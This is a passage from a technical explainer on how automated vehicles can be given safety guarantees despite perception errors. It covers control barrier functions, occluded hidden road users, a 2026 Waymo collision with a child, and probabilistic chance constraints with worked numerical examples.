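| Whether anything obstructs the lane | Correct answer, distance within ±5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Whether the obstruction is a vehicle or a static object | Correct answer, distance within ±25 cm, speed within ±0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |

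These numbers are proposals, not results that any perception system has achieved. In the same slides, Czarnecki says that engineers cannot currently assure machine learning to the certainty that collision avoidance requires, and he sees its role in reducing risk further ahead. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) gives a less demanding example, a following-distance controller that uses an estimate of road friction. The maximum allowed uncertainty is 10⁻⁵ while a human driver supervises and 10⁻⁶ otherwise.

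With any such confidence level, the method is no longer strictly worst-case, because the true state may lie outside the credible set. A stricter level makes this less likely but usually enlarges the set. For example, the car may be able to identify the object ahead as a vehicle at an error probability of 10⁻⁴, but only as an obstruction at 10⁻⁹.

### Rewriting a controller automatically

Software can tighten the safety rule for some controllers. Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues developed a tool for Event-B in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021). Event-B is a formal language that describes a system as a set of events. Each event has a guard (the condition under which it can happen) and an action (which changes the state).

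One example is a heater for a pool with an unstable water supply. After each unpredictable change in temperature, the controller must bring the water to between 30°C and 40°C. It heats water that is too cold and cools water that is too hot. If the temperature is within the range, the controller may make any change that keeps it there. Exactly one of these three events is possible at each temperature. With perfect perception, the controller is safe.

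The tool first injects the uncertainty by duplicating the state, so that the model contains both a true temperature and a perceived one, which may differ by up to 3°C. The controller's guards now use the perceived temperature, while its actions and the safety requirement still apply to the true one. The problem appears when, for example, the perceived temperature is 29°C and the true one is 32°C. The controller may heat the water by 11°C to reach 40°C, but the water ends up at 43°C.

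The tool then finds which of the original events might apply to each reading. With an error of up to 3°C, a reading of 29°C means that the true temperature is between 26°C and 32°C, so the water may be too cold or already within the range. The tool creates a new event for this combination. Three original events give up to seven combinations, including each event alone, and the tool removes any that cannot occur. For example, with an error of up to 3°C, no single reading can come from both water that is too cold and water that is too hot, but with an error of up to 7°C, a reading of 35°C could come from either.

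The first method, *action-preserving robustification*, allows a combined event to do only what all of its original events would permit. At a reading of 29°C, the controller must heat by at least 4°C in case the water is at 26°C, and by no more than 8°C in case it is at 32°C. Any amount from 4°C to 8°C is therefore safe. The new controller does only what the original could have done with perfect perception, so it is safe if the original is.

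If the original events have no action in common, the tool tries *action-repurposing robustification*. This takes an action from one event and uses it wherever it is safe in every possible true state, even if the original controller would not have used it in some of those states.

Kobayashi and colleagues compare the two methods on a heater with an extra "ecological" rule, which limits temperature changes to 4°C when the water is already within the range. They ask how inaccurate the sensor can be:

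- **Action-preserving robustification tolerates errors of up to 2°C.** If the error can be $\Delta$, a reading of $30 - \Delta$ may come from any temperature between $30 - 2\Delta$ and 30°C. The coldest water needs $2\Delta$ of heating, but the ecological rule allows only 4°C at 30°C.
- **Action-repurposing robustification tolerates errors of up to 5°C.** It gives up the ecological rule and uses the heating action throughout. The possible temperatures span $2\Delta$, and heating moves all of them by the same amount, so they fit into the 10°C target range only if $\Delta$ is at most 5°C.

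With a larger error, no single amount of heating is safe, and the designer must buy a better sensor or relax the requirement. The calculation shows how accurate the sensor must be, and which of the original rules the designer would have to give up with a cheaper one. Perception contracts also start from the safety requirement and work out what perception must provide. The evidence is limited to a simple heater that acts in discrete steps. The model also assumes that every new reading is within the error limit, so errors never accumulate, whereas they can when a vehicle estimates its position from its own movements.

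### Barrier functions

A moving vehicle can be in a safe position but travelling too fast to stay safe. Control engineers often handle this with a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is inside a chosen safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. To keep the system in the safe set, the controller chooses a command $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

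Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows $h$ to decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. The function $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, some command satisfies the condition. The controller usually changes its original command as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

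Suppose a robot whose speed can be set directly is driving towards a wall. If $h$ is its distance from the wall in metres and $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition limits the robot to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away.

This calculation uses the true distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a version for estimated states. Its condition can be written as

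$$\dot{h}(\hat{x},u) - \varepsilon\,(c_1 + c_2\lVert u\rVert) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{x}))$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state, $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error in it, and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the size of the command. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are limits on how quickly the terms of the original condition can change from one state to another. The size of the command matters because a command may have different effects in different possible states. For the robot, $c_1$ is 1 and $c_2$ is 0. If the distance may be wrong by 0.4 m, the speed limit at a perceived distance of 2 m falls from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s, and the robot stops when the wall appears to be 0.4 m away.

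In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and was not supposed to go beyond 2 m. With the standard controller, its estimated position stayed within the limit, but its true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust controller and an error bound of 0.4 m, both positions stayed within the limit. The researchers had set the bound using a motion-capture system that measured the Segway's position independently. The experiment supports the method under those conditions but does not show that the camera's error would stay below 0.4 m elsewhere.

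### When no action is left

Large sensor errors can leave a controller without any command that is safe in every state the reading allows. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity must stay between −1 and 1 but drifts away from zero unless the controller pushes it back. If the reading is 0 and the error can be 0.8, the true value may be −0.8, which requires a push upwards, or 0.8, which requires a push downwards. Under the paper's barrier condition, a reading of 0 leaves no safe command once the error can exceed about 0.58, although 0 would be the easiest place to stay safe with perfect perception.

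A controller can also obey the tightened condition at every step and still reach a state in which no command satisfies it. Nanayakkara and colleagues found this from several starting points when they simulated a system with two variables and an error of up to 0.5 in each. They prove that a safe command always exists if pushing in the same direction helps throughout the safe set. Following a car is similar, since braking harder helps whatever the true gap is. Where the helpful direction varies, they add a second barrier function that keeps the system in a region where that direction stays the same. A third function may be needed to keep the second feasible, and so on, which is why they call the method recursive. Not every system has a suitable set of these functions, and the proof assumes that commands can be as strong as necessary, whereas a car's braking force is limited.

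*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with systems whose actuators are limited. The controller keeps the estimated state inside a shrunken version of the safe set, which guarantees that the true state is safe. Within this smaller set, there is always at least one safe way to control the system.

Steering around an obstacle is harder than braking, because the vehicle may have to go left in one possible state and right in another. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared several methods on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), with 1,000 runs for each method and noise level. At a noise parameter of 0.3, the results included:

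| Method | How it handles error | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | Ignores it | 17.7% | 0% |
| Robust, smaller setting | Adds a margin that does not adapt to the error | 15.5% | 0% |
| Robust, larger setting | Adds a margin that does not adapt to the error | 3.8% | 0% |
| Duality method | Requires a command that is safe in every possible state | 0% | 2.0% |
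| Drift-measurement-robust | Covers the worst-case drift, but uses only the estimated state for the effect of the command | 0% | 0% |

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents the two robust methods with fixed settings and shows how to construct them without knowing the size of the error. This makes them easy to apply, but a setting that works for small errors may be too weak for large ones. The duality method had no unsafe runs, but it sometimes failed to reach the goal in time. It also took about 45 milliseconds to calculate each step, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the drift-measurement-robust method.

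The last method in the table, developed by Rober and colleagues, avoids indecision by no longer requiring the command to help in every possible state. It therefore cannot always guarantee safety, although a further calculation can sometimes certify the chosen command. They also trained a neural network to set the margin, which was faster still but has no formal guarantee. They tested this version on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm to its estimated position. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten for a standard barrier function. With so few trials, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence.

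A method may also fail to find a safe action that exists. An exact solution tracks every set of states the system might be in, given its readings so far. Even six states have 63 such sets, and the number roughly doubles with each additional state. Yang and Ozay, in *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information*, propose methods that need less computation because they do not track these sets. In one of their examples, the system has six states and never moves, and its sensor may confuse neighbouring states. The exact solution finds three states from which the system is certain to stay safe. One of the simpler methods finds none, because it requires the controller to push the system far enough into the safe region to make up for the sensor error, which is impossible when the system never moves. A failure to find a safe action therefore does not always mean a better sensor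 is needed.

### Where the error bound comes from

All these guarantees assume that the errors stay within the stated bound. Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such an assumption with certainty. Any series of measurements has some chance, however small, of being wildly wrong. Combining more measurements reduces that chance, but a car often has to react before it can collect enough of them. They say that treating a probabilistic limit as a worst case "simply buries the problem". *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise holds that perception cannot meet an accuracy requirement with probability 1, and models deviations from the requirement as random variables.

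The bound can still be useful. It may be possible to prove mathematically that the controller is safe when errors stay within the bound, even if measurements are needed to find out how often they do.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into much narrower sets of conditions, which they call *micro-operational design domains*. One might cover dry, level roads and another icy hills. Each has strict limits on quantities such as friction, and engineers prove safety within those limits where they can. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right domain. In the earlier example, the car could follow at 40.4 m on a dry road and at 206 m only when there might be ice. But if it mistook ice for a dry road, the dry-road proof would not apply.

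### Objects that perception misses

No finite margin helps if perception misses the lead car entirely, because there is then no perceived distance or speed to adjust. (With road users hidden behind an obstruction, the car can at least work out which areas it cannot see.)

The uncertainty set can include missed objects, but the resulting rule may be useless. Suppose Kobayashi and colleagues' method were applied to the pedestrian crossing, and the reading "nobody detected" could mean that the crossing was either empty or occupied. The car would drive through an empty crossing but stop at an occupied one, so action-preserving robustification would fail because the two cases share no action. Action-repurposing robustification could use stopping in both cases, but the car would then stop at every crossing.

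*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes a probabilistic approach instead. It treats failed detections as a separate source of uncertainty and calculates a lower limit on how often a robot will travel safely despite them. It reserves part of the total permitted risk for surroundings in which the robot's vision-language model (a model that interprets both images and text) cannot make safe detections. The safety margin can then be calculated without those surroundings, so the robot does not need a margin large enough for the worst of them everywhere it goes.

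## What should a car assume about places it cannot see?

A parked van can hide a child from sensors that are working perfectly. Engineers call this *occlusion*. Nothing in the perceived state is wrong, but the readings carry no information about the space behind the van, so the uncertainty set contains true states with a child there and true states without one. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines the occluded area as the part of the map that is neither visible to the car nor filled by an object. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) also includes everything beyond sensor range.

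The car can tell which areas are hidden, so it can at least drive more carefully near them, but it cannot take that precaution for a pedestrian in plain view whom its perception system has missed.

### Why the strict worst case forbids driving

Suppose a child behind the van stays out of sight until she steps past its side, 1 m from the car's path. If she runs at 3 m/s, she reaches the path in a third of a second, before a car that takes 0.5 s to respond has begun to brake. Driving more slowly shortens the stretch of road on which the car would hit her but never eliminates it, because at any speed above zero there is a moment when the car is too close to stop. If a rule required the car to avoid every possible child, the car could never pass the van. Wang and colleagues make the same point about junctions, where a car might be unable to move forward until it had seen the whole hidden area.

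Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. They point out that a car surrounded by others has no such action, even when it can see them all, because any of them could swerve into it. A usable rule therefore has to assume that hidden road users will not do some of the things they physically could.

### Everywhere a hidden car could be

*Set-based prediction* keeps the worst-case approach but limits what a hidden road user can do. Orzechowski and colleagues start with the boundary of the area the car can see and find where it crosses a traffic lane. At each relevant crossing they place one virtual vehicle, which can be anywhere along that piece of the boundary and can have any speed and direction within fixed limits.

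The next step is to calculate everywhere this vehicle could go. If it can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction, then after time $t$ it must be within $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With a starting speed of 6 to 10 m/s and an acceleration of up to 10 m/s², after one second it could be between 1 m and 15 m ahead of its starting point, and up to 5 m to either side. A second calculation assumes that the vehicle follows its lane and stays below a top speed. The prediction includes only the places that both calculations allow.

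The car may carry out a plan only if it avoids all of these places and ends in a safe manoeuvre, such as stopping before the junction. At each step, the planner looks for a new such plan. If it finds none, the car follows the safe ending of the previous plan, which the planner has already checked. This argument does not depend on predicting other drivers' intentions well, but it does require the car to start in a safe state, know its position on an accurate map, and correctly detect visible obstacles and hidden areas.

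For example, suppose the car wants to cross a main road with a speed limit of 50 km/h and can see 40 m along it before a building blocks the view. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest allowing for ordinary speeding with a top speed of, say, 110% of the limit, which is 55 km/h here. A hidden vehicle could then arrive in 2.6 s. If crossing takes 4 s, the car has to wait or edge forward until it can see 61 m. (A more recent paper, *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026), searches for the most dangerous path that a hidden vehicle could take.)

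### How fast the car may go

For a car that approaches a hidden area on its own road, the main question is whether it can stop within the distance that it can see to be clear. If the car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and then brakes at $b$, it can stop within a distance $D$ as long as

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bD}$$

With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the limits are:

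| Distance that must be enough to stop | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |
| 5 m | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |

Halving the distance from 10 m to 5 m does not quite halve the speed, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. In the formula, the hidden road user is an obstacle that appears at distance $D$ and stays there. An oncoming vehicle would cover part of that distance, so the car would have to drive more slowly.

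### What the car saw a moment ago

The car does not have to treat every hidden area as if it had never seen it. Let $H_k$ be the set of places where an unseen road user could be at step $k$, and let $V_{k+1}$ be the area that the car can see at the next step. Then

$$H_{k+1} = \text{Reach}(H_k) \setminus V_{k+1}$$

where $\text{Reach}(H_k)$ contains every place that a road user could get to from $H_k$ in one step. In words, the hidden road user may have moved, but cannot now be anywhere that the car can see to be empty.

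Suppose the car has just seen that the nearest 40 m of a side road are empty when a lorry pulls up and blocks the view. After one second, a vehicle that was beyond that stretch and moving at 55 km/h could have travelled about 15 m into it, so the nearest 25 m must still be empty. If the car did not remember the earlier view, it would have to allow for a vehicle directly behind the lorry. After 2.6 s the memory no longer helps, because the hidden vehicle could have covered the whole 40 m.

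This reasoning works only if $H_k$ includes every place that a road user could come from. A person can get out of a parked car or come through a front door onto a pavement that was empty a second earlier, so for pedestrians the set has to include the insides of vehicles and buildings along the road.

### Who chooses the assumed speeds

One of the five RSS principles is to be careful in areas with limited visibility. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. So a car should compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but it does not have to compensate for every possible mistake. For road users it cannot see, the car assumes a limit on how fast they might be moving.

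IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, similarly sets out which assumptions a developer has to make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, including hidden ones. These assumptions concern quantities such as maximum speed and acceleration. The standard does not supply the numbers, so developers have to choose and justify them unless a regulator does.

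The choice of assumption can determine whether a car may use a street at all. Suppose a 4.8 m long car, with the same brakes and response time as before, passes a gap between parked vehicles from which someone might step out. To be safe, it must at every moment be able either to stop before the gap or to get completely past it before the person reaches its path. At a constant speed, this is possible only if the person needs at least 1.8 s to get there, and at that minimum the car must drive at about 27 km/h. If the car assumes a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s, it therefore has to stay 1.8 m away from the parked vehicles, but for a child running at 3 m/s the distance rises to 5.3 m, which few streets have room for.

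Orzechowski and colleagues leave out states that are physically impossible and states in which the car would not be to blame for an accident, such as when the other vehicle is speeding excessively. For the same reason, they ignore hidden vehicles that do not have right of way and vehicles approaching from behind in the same lane. These exclusions make the calculation manageable, but they also mean the car is required to avoid only collisions that would be its fault, rather than all collisions.

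If a real driver exceeds the assumed speed, the proof no longer applies. At the main road in the earlier example, the car may start to cross once it sees that 61 m are clear. A driver doing 70 km/h covers 78 m in the 4 s the crossing takes, so a vehicle hidden 70 m away would reach the junction before the car had left it. The two might not collide, because each can see the other by then and at least one may be able to brake. But even if they did, the car would have met its specification.

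### Accepting a small probability of a collision

Wang and colleagues do not require certainty. They argue that in some hidden areas no way of driving is safe with probability 1, so they instead require the car to stay safe with a probability of more than $1 - \varepsilon$, where the designer chooses $\varepsilon$. (Engineers call a limit of this kind a chance constraint.)

Let $\Psi$ be the probability that the car will stay safe over the next few seconds, given what it can observe. Their condition limits how quickly this probability may fall:

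$$\dot{\Psi} \ge -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

This condition has the same form as the one for a control barrier function, with a probability in place of a distance. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$ in their simulations. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the probability $\Psi$ is 0.95, $\Psi$ may fall by at most 0.01 per second. At 0.90 it must not fall, and at 0.85 it must rise by at least 0.01 per second. Wang and colleagues prove that if $\Psi$ starts high enough and the car always meets the condition, $\Psi$ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$. The condition is a specification that can be checked because it depends only on what the car can observe, although the probability comes from a model of hidden pedestrians.

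The probability $\Psi$ was estimated by simulating many drives from each combination of position and speed. In each simulation, the car drove normally until a pedestrian came into view, then braked. The estimate was the proportion of drives without a collision, which the controller looked up in a table while driving.

They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator at a junction where a parked truck hid the pedestrians. The pedestrians came out at random times and crossed at 1 m/s. Each entry shows the proportion of 50 runs that were safe and the travel time:

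| Controller | Start 180 m away at 2 m/s | Start 120 m away at 6 m/s | Start 60 m away at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic condition | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes whenever the estimated risk is not zero | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Plans for the worst hidden pedestrian | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
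| Holds a target speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The required probability was 95% for the middle column and 90% for the other two. The probabilistic controller exceeded this in every column and was faster than the three cautious alternatives. It typically slowed well before the junction, then accelerated through it once past a critical point.

Fifty runs are too few to confirm the 95% target, since one collision in 50 is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%. The first column is also of little use for comparing the methods, because simply holding a target speed was safe in every run. The fourth controller had collisions even though it planned for the worst case and assumed the correct walking speed. Wang and colleagues attribute these collisions to errors in its model of the car's own movement, and that model is another environment assumption that can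 fail.

A more basic limitation is that the pedestrians in the test followed the same random pattern as those used to calculate $\Psi$. The results therefore do not show how safe the car would be if more people crossed than the model predicts, or if they ran. The tolerances are also far too high for real roads, where a car passes many hidden areas on every trip. The results do show how much time a car can save when it does not have to allow for every possibility.

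### Moving to see more

A car can also reduce the hidden area by changing its position. Suppose someone is standing 1 m beyond a parked van and half a metre in from the line of its outer side. A sensor at the front of the car, 2 m out from the van, can first see this person clearly from 5 m away. If the car moves over so that the sensor is 4.5 m out, it can see them from 10 m. By the earlier calculation, this raises the safe speed from 19 km/h to 30 km/h. Wang and colleagues mention changing lanes for this purpose, though on a narrow road this would put the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

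Edging forward at a junction lets the car see more of the road, and a planner can take into account what the car will see later. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, treat the situation as a game against a hidden road user who tries to cause a collision. The car can react once the opponent comes into view, so it does not have to commit in advance to one manoeuvre for every possible opponent. A plan that ignores this is more cautious than necessary.

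### When the car stops seeing

Relying on future observations is risky if they might not arrive. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) considers a car whose perception fails while it is tracking an obstacle, such as a cat on the road. If the car expects to keep seeing the cat, it can plan to drive through places the cat might reach, as long as it sees that the cat isn't there when the time comes. But if perception could fail at any moment, the car needs a manoeuvre that avoids everywhere the cat could go.

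One method is to calculate every place an obstacle could reach from its last known position, then work backwards to find the states from which the car can avoid all of those places without any further observations. These states form the *eyes-closed safety kernel*. As long as the car stays inside it, the car will still have a safe manoeuvre if it loses sight of the obstacle. The same calculation covers obstacles the car has never seen, if they start anywhere beyond its sensor range.

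In their example, the car and the obstacle move on an open plane, and the car has a higher top speed (4 against 3) and can turn more sharply. The car can escape from almost every starting position. It cannot escape if the two are already colliding, or if it is heading towards the obstacle and cannot turn away in time. On a real road, kerbs and other traffic would rule out many of these escapes. The calculation also becomes exponentially harder as the model gains variables, although the car can look up the finished result within milliseconds.

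The guarantee applies only if the car detects the loss immediately. This is plausible when a camera stops sending images, but not when the perception system misses a pedestrian and outputs an empty road.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the fifth, went round the front of it and crossed the road quickly, coming out from behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The child reported minor injuries. Federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside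 Elementary School* show that this was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked hard to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the car has less than a fifth of the energy at 6 mph that it has at 14 mph. But the comparison covers only how quickly the driver brakes once the child is visible, and does not address whether a careful human would have been driving at 17 mph at that point.

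The car was travelling below the 25 mph speed limit and, by Waymo's account, responded immediately to what it could see. It did not meet the stricter specification of being able to stop for someone who comes out from between the queuing vehicles. Remembering that the road had been empty would not have helped, because the child had been inside one of the vehicles. A rule based on blame might not have covered her, because she was running across the street mid-block.

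A slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the crash. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect. If the child had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard from 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her, whatever its response time. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site.

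There was also plenty of evidence that children might be nearby. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, notes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. A child running out between stopped vehicles was reasonably foreseeable, so a specification that required only obeying the 25 mph limit and braking promptly was too weak for that street at that time. Driving the next 100 m at 15 mph instead of 17 mph would have added less than two seconds to the trip.

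NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school during drop-off hours, and how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones. NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined the probable cause by early September 2026.

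## Can safety be specified as a probability?

Because perception may miss a pedestrian, a worst-case rule makes the car stop at every crossing. A probabilistic rule weakens the requirement from "the crossing is empty" to "given the readings, the crossing is empty with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number that someone has to choose. The new requirement is about the car's *belief*, a probability distribution over possible true states given the sensor readings so far. The car can compute this belief, so it can check the requirement and no longer has to stop at every crossing.

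### Chance constraints

The weakened requirement is a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability of failure like the one that Wang and colleagues used for hidden pedestrians. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a planner that looks for the best sequence of controls subject to such a limit. For the following distance, the constraint is

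$$P(d > d_{\min} \mid \text{readings}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Suppose the car knows both speeds exactly and, given the readings, the true gap is normally distributed around the perceived gap with a standard deviation of 1 m. The probability that the true gap is more than 3.1 m shorter than the perceived gap is then 10⁻³, so for δ = 10⁻³ the perceived gap must be at least 43.5 m instead of 40.4 m. For δ = 10⁻⁹, the margin is 6.0 m and the perceived gap must be at least 46.4 m. Making the risk a million times smaller adds only 2.9 m to the required gap, because large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution.

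Real sensor errors may not follow a normal distribution so closely. Suppose one reading in a thousand has a standard deviation of 3 m instead of 1 m, perhaps because of spray from a lorry. The overall standard deviation rises only to 1.004 m, so an engineer who measured nothing else would hardly notice. The 3.1 m margin still works almost as intended, failing 1.15 times in a thousand instead of once. But the 6.0 m margin now fails about 23 times in a million, which is 23,000 times the intended rate. Restoring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would take a margin of 14.3 m. Lowering δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ therefore makes the margin depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution instead of on errors that engineers can measure.

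PURSS, the version of RSS that uses intervals instead of exact values, connects worst-case margins to probability in a similar way. Hoss and colleagues report that the confidence level of PURSS's world model is a lower bound on the probability that the actions PURSS permits are really safe.

### What the probability ranges over

In the constraint above, the readings are fixed and the true state is uncertain. A detector's error rate is a different probability, in which the true state is fixed and the reading varies.

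A hypothetical detector misses 1% of pedestrians and never reports one at an empty crossing. If 10% of crossings are occupied, the probability that someone is there after a reading of "nobody detected" is 0.11%. Outside a school at the end of the day, the crossing might be occupied half the times a car approaches, which raises the probability to 1.0%. With δ = 0.5%, the car may drive through the first crossing but not the second, although the detector is equally good at both. The occupancy rate is therefore an environment assumption, and if it is wrong, the belief is wrong even when the detector performs exactly as specified.

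Time adds another ambiguity. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In the requirement "the gap is always long enough", the probability can go in two places:

$$\text{always } P(d > d_{\min}) \ge 0.999 \qquad\qquad P(\text{always } d > d_{\min}) \ge 0.999$$

The left-hand version limits the risk at each moment. Over 100 moments, the chance of at least one violation could still be 9.5% if the errors are independent, or as low as 0.1% if they all occur together. The right-hand version limits the risk over the whole period, but the car cannot check it without information about how errors at different moments are related.

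Several extensions of temporal logic build in such probabilities. In the chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL) of Jha, Raman, Sadigh and Seshia (2018), the basic conditions are chance constraints, which a formula can combine with "always", "until", "and" and "or". Sadigh and Kapoor's (2016) probabilistic signal temporal logic is similar, but for conditions that depend on what a classifier has inferred from sensor data. In both, the probability applies to each condition separately, as in the left-hand formula, and is taken over uncertain quantities such as the position of an obstacle. *Probabilistic Safety Programs* (2016) also allows combinations of probabilistic conditions, which a single chance constraint cannot express. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a logic whose formulas refer directly to probability distributions, so a requirement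 can concern the belief itself. Such a logic could express a rule such as "do not turn until the position estimate is accurate to half a metre".

### Risk-based safety envelopes

A safety envelope is the space a car has to keep clear around itself, such as the RSS minimum distance. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) limit the probability that the envelope the car uses is smaller than the one it would need if it could observe everything. They calculate the envelope by repeated worst-case analysis and apply the method to RSS.

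For a simplified illustration, suppose the car is unsure how fast the lead car is travelling:

| True speed of the lead car | Probability | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 90% | 40.4 m |
| 19 m/s | 9% | 42.8 m |
| 18 m/s | 1% | 45.1 m |

With a risk threshold of 2%, the car may use 42.8 m, because there is only a 1% chance that it needs more. With a threshold of 0.5%, it must use 45.1 m. The result is an ordinary distance, so the rest of the rule can stay the same. The threshold also applies to perception and planning together, which avoids having to work out what two separate specifications imply for the whole car.

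Bernhard and colleagues compared their method with several other safety architectures in a simulated highway merge. Their method let them adjust the balance between safety and performance according to the chosen risk level and the amount of perceptual uncertainty. The simulation supports using the threshold to control caution. Whether a 1% threshold would lead to violations 1% of the time on a real motorway depends on whether the car's probabilities are right, and a violation is not the same as a collision.

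### Planning with beliefs

A car can often improve its belief by waiting or moving, so a planner may need to consider what the car will learn later. The standard model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward or cost. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every belief.

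After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $z$, the car updates its belief $b$ as follows:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'')\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $O$ gives the probabilities of the observation. The sum over $s$ predicts the new state from the old belief, $O$ corrects the prediction, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

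*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) includes a driving example in which a green traffic light has a 10% chance of turning yellow at each step. A car that has just seen a green light therefore predicts a 90% chance of green and a 10% chance of yellow at the next step. Suppose its camera then reports yellow, which it does for 80% of yellow lights and 5% of green ones. Multiplying each predicted probability by the corresponding camera rate gives 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for yellow and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for green, so the updated probability of yellow is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%.

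Updating a belief is much easier than finding the best policy. A belief contains a probability for every state, and the planner must consider how each possible sequence of actions and observations would change it. With three actions and ten possible observations, there are 30 combinations per step and about 590 trillion sequences after ten steps. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that no algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP. Restricting the policy to a fixed amount of memory makes the problem solvable in principle, but it is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

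In the driving example, a car crosses a small city with traffic lights at the junctions and a pedestrian who ignores them. The car can see only the lights directly in front of it and has a belief about the others. The researchers tried three specifications. The first only requires the car to reach its destination. The second also requires that the pedestrian never be behind the car long enough to read its number plate. The third forbids the car to speed near the pedestrian. On a 3 × 3 grid, the first specification produced a model with 2,916 states, which took 51 seconds to solve. The other two produced models with 26,244 states each, which took 350 and 475 seconds. On a 4 × 4 grid, the models had 243 times as many states, and the software timed out on all three.

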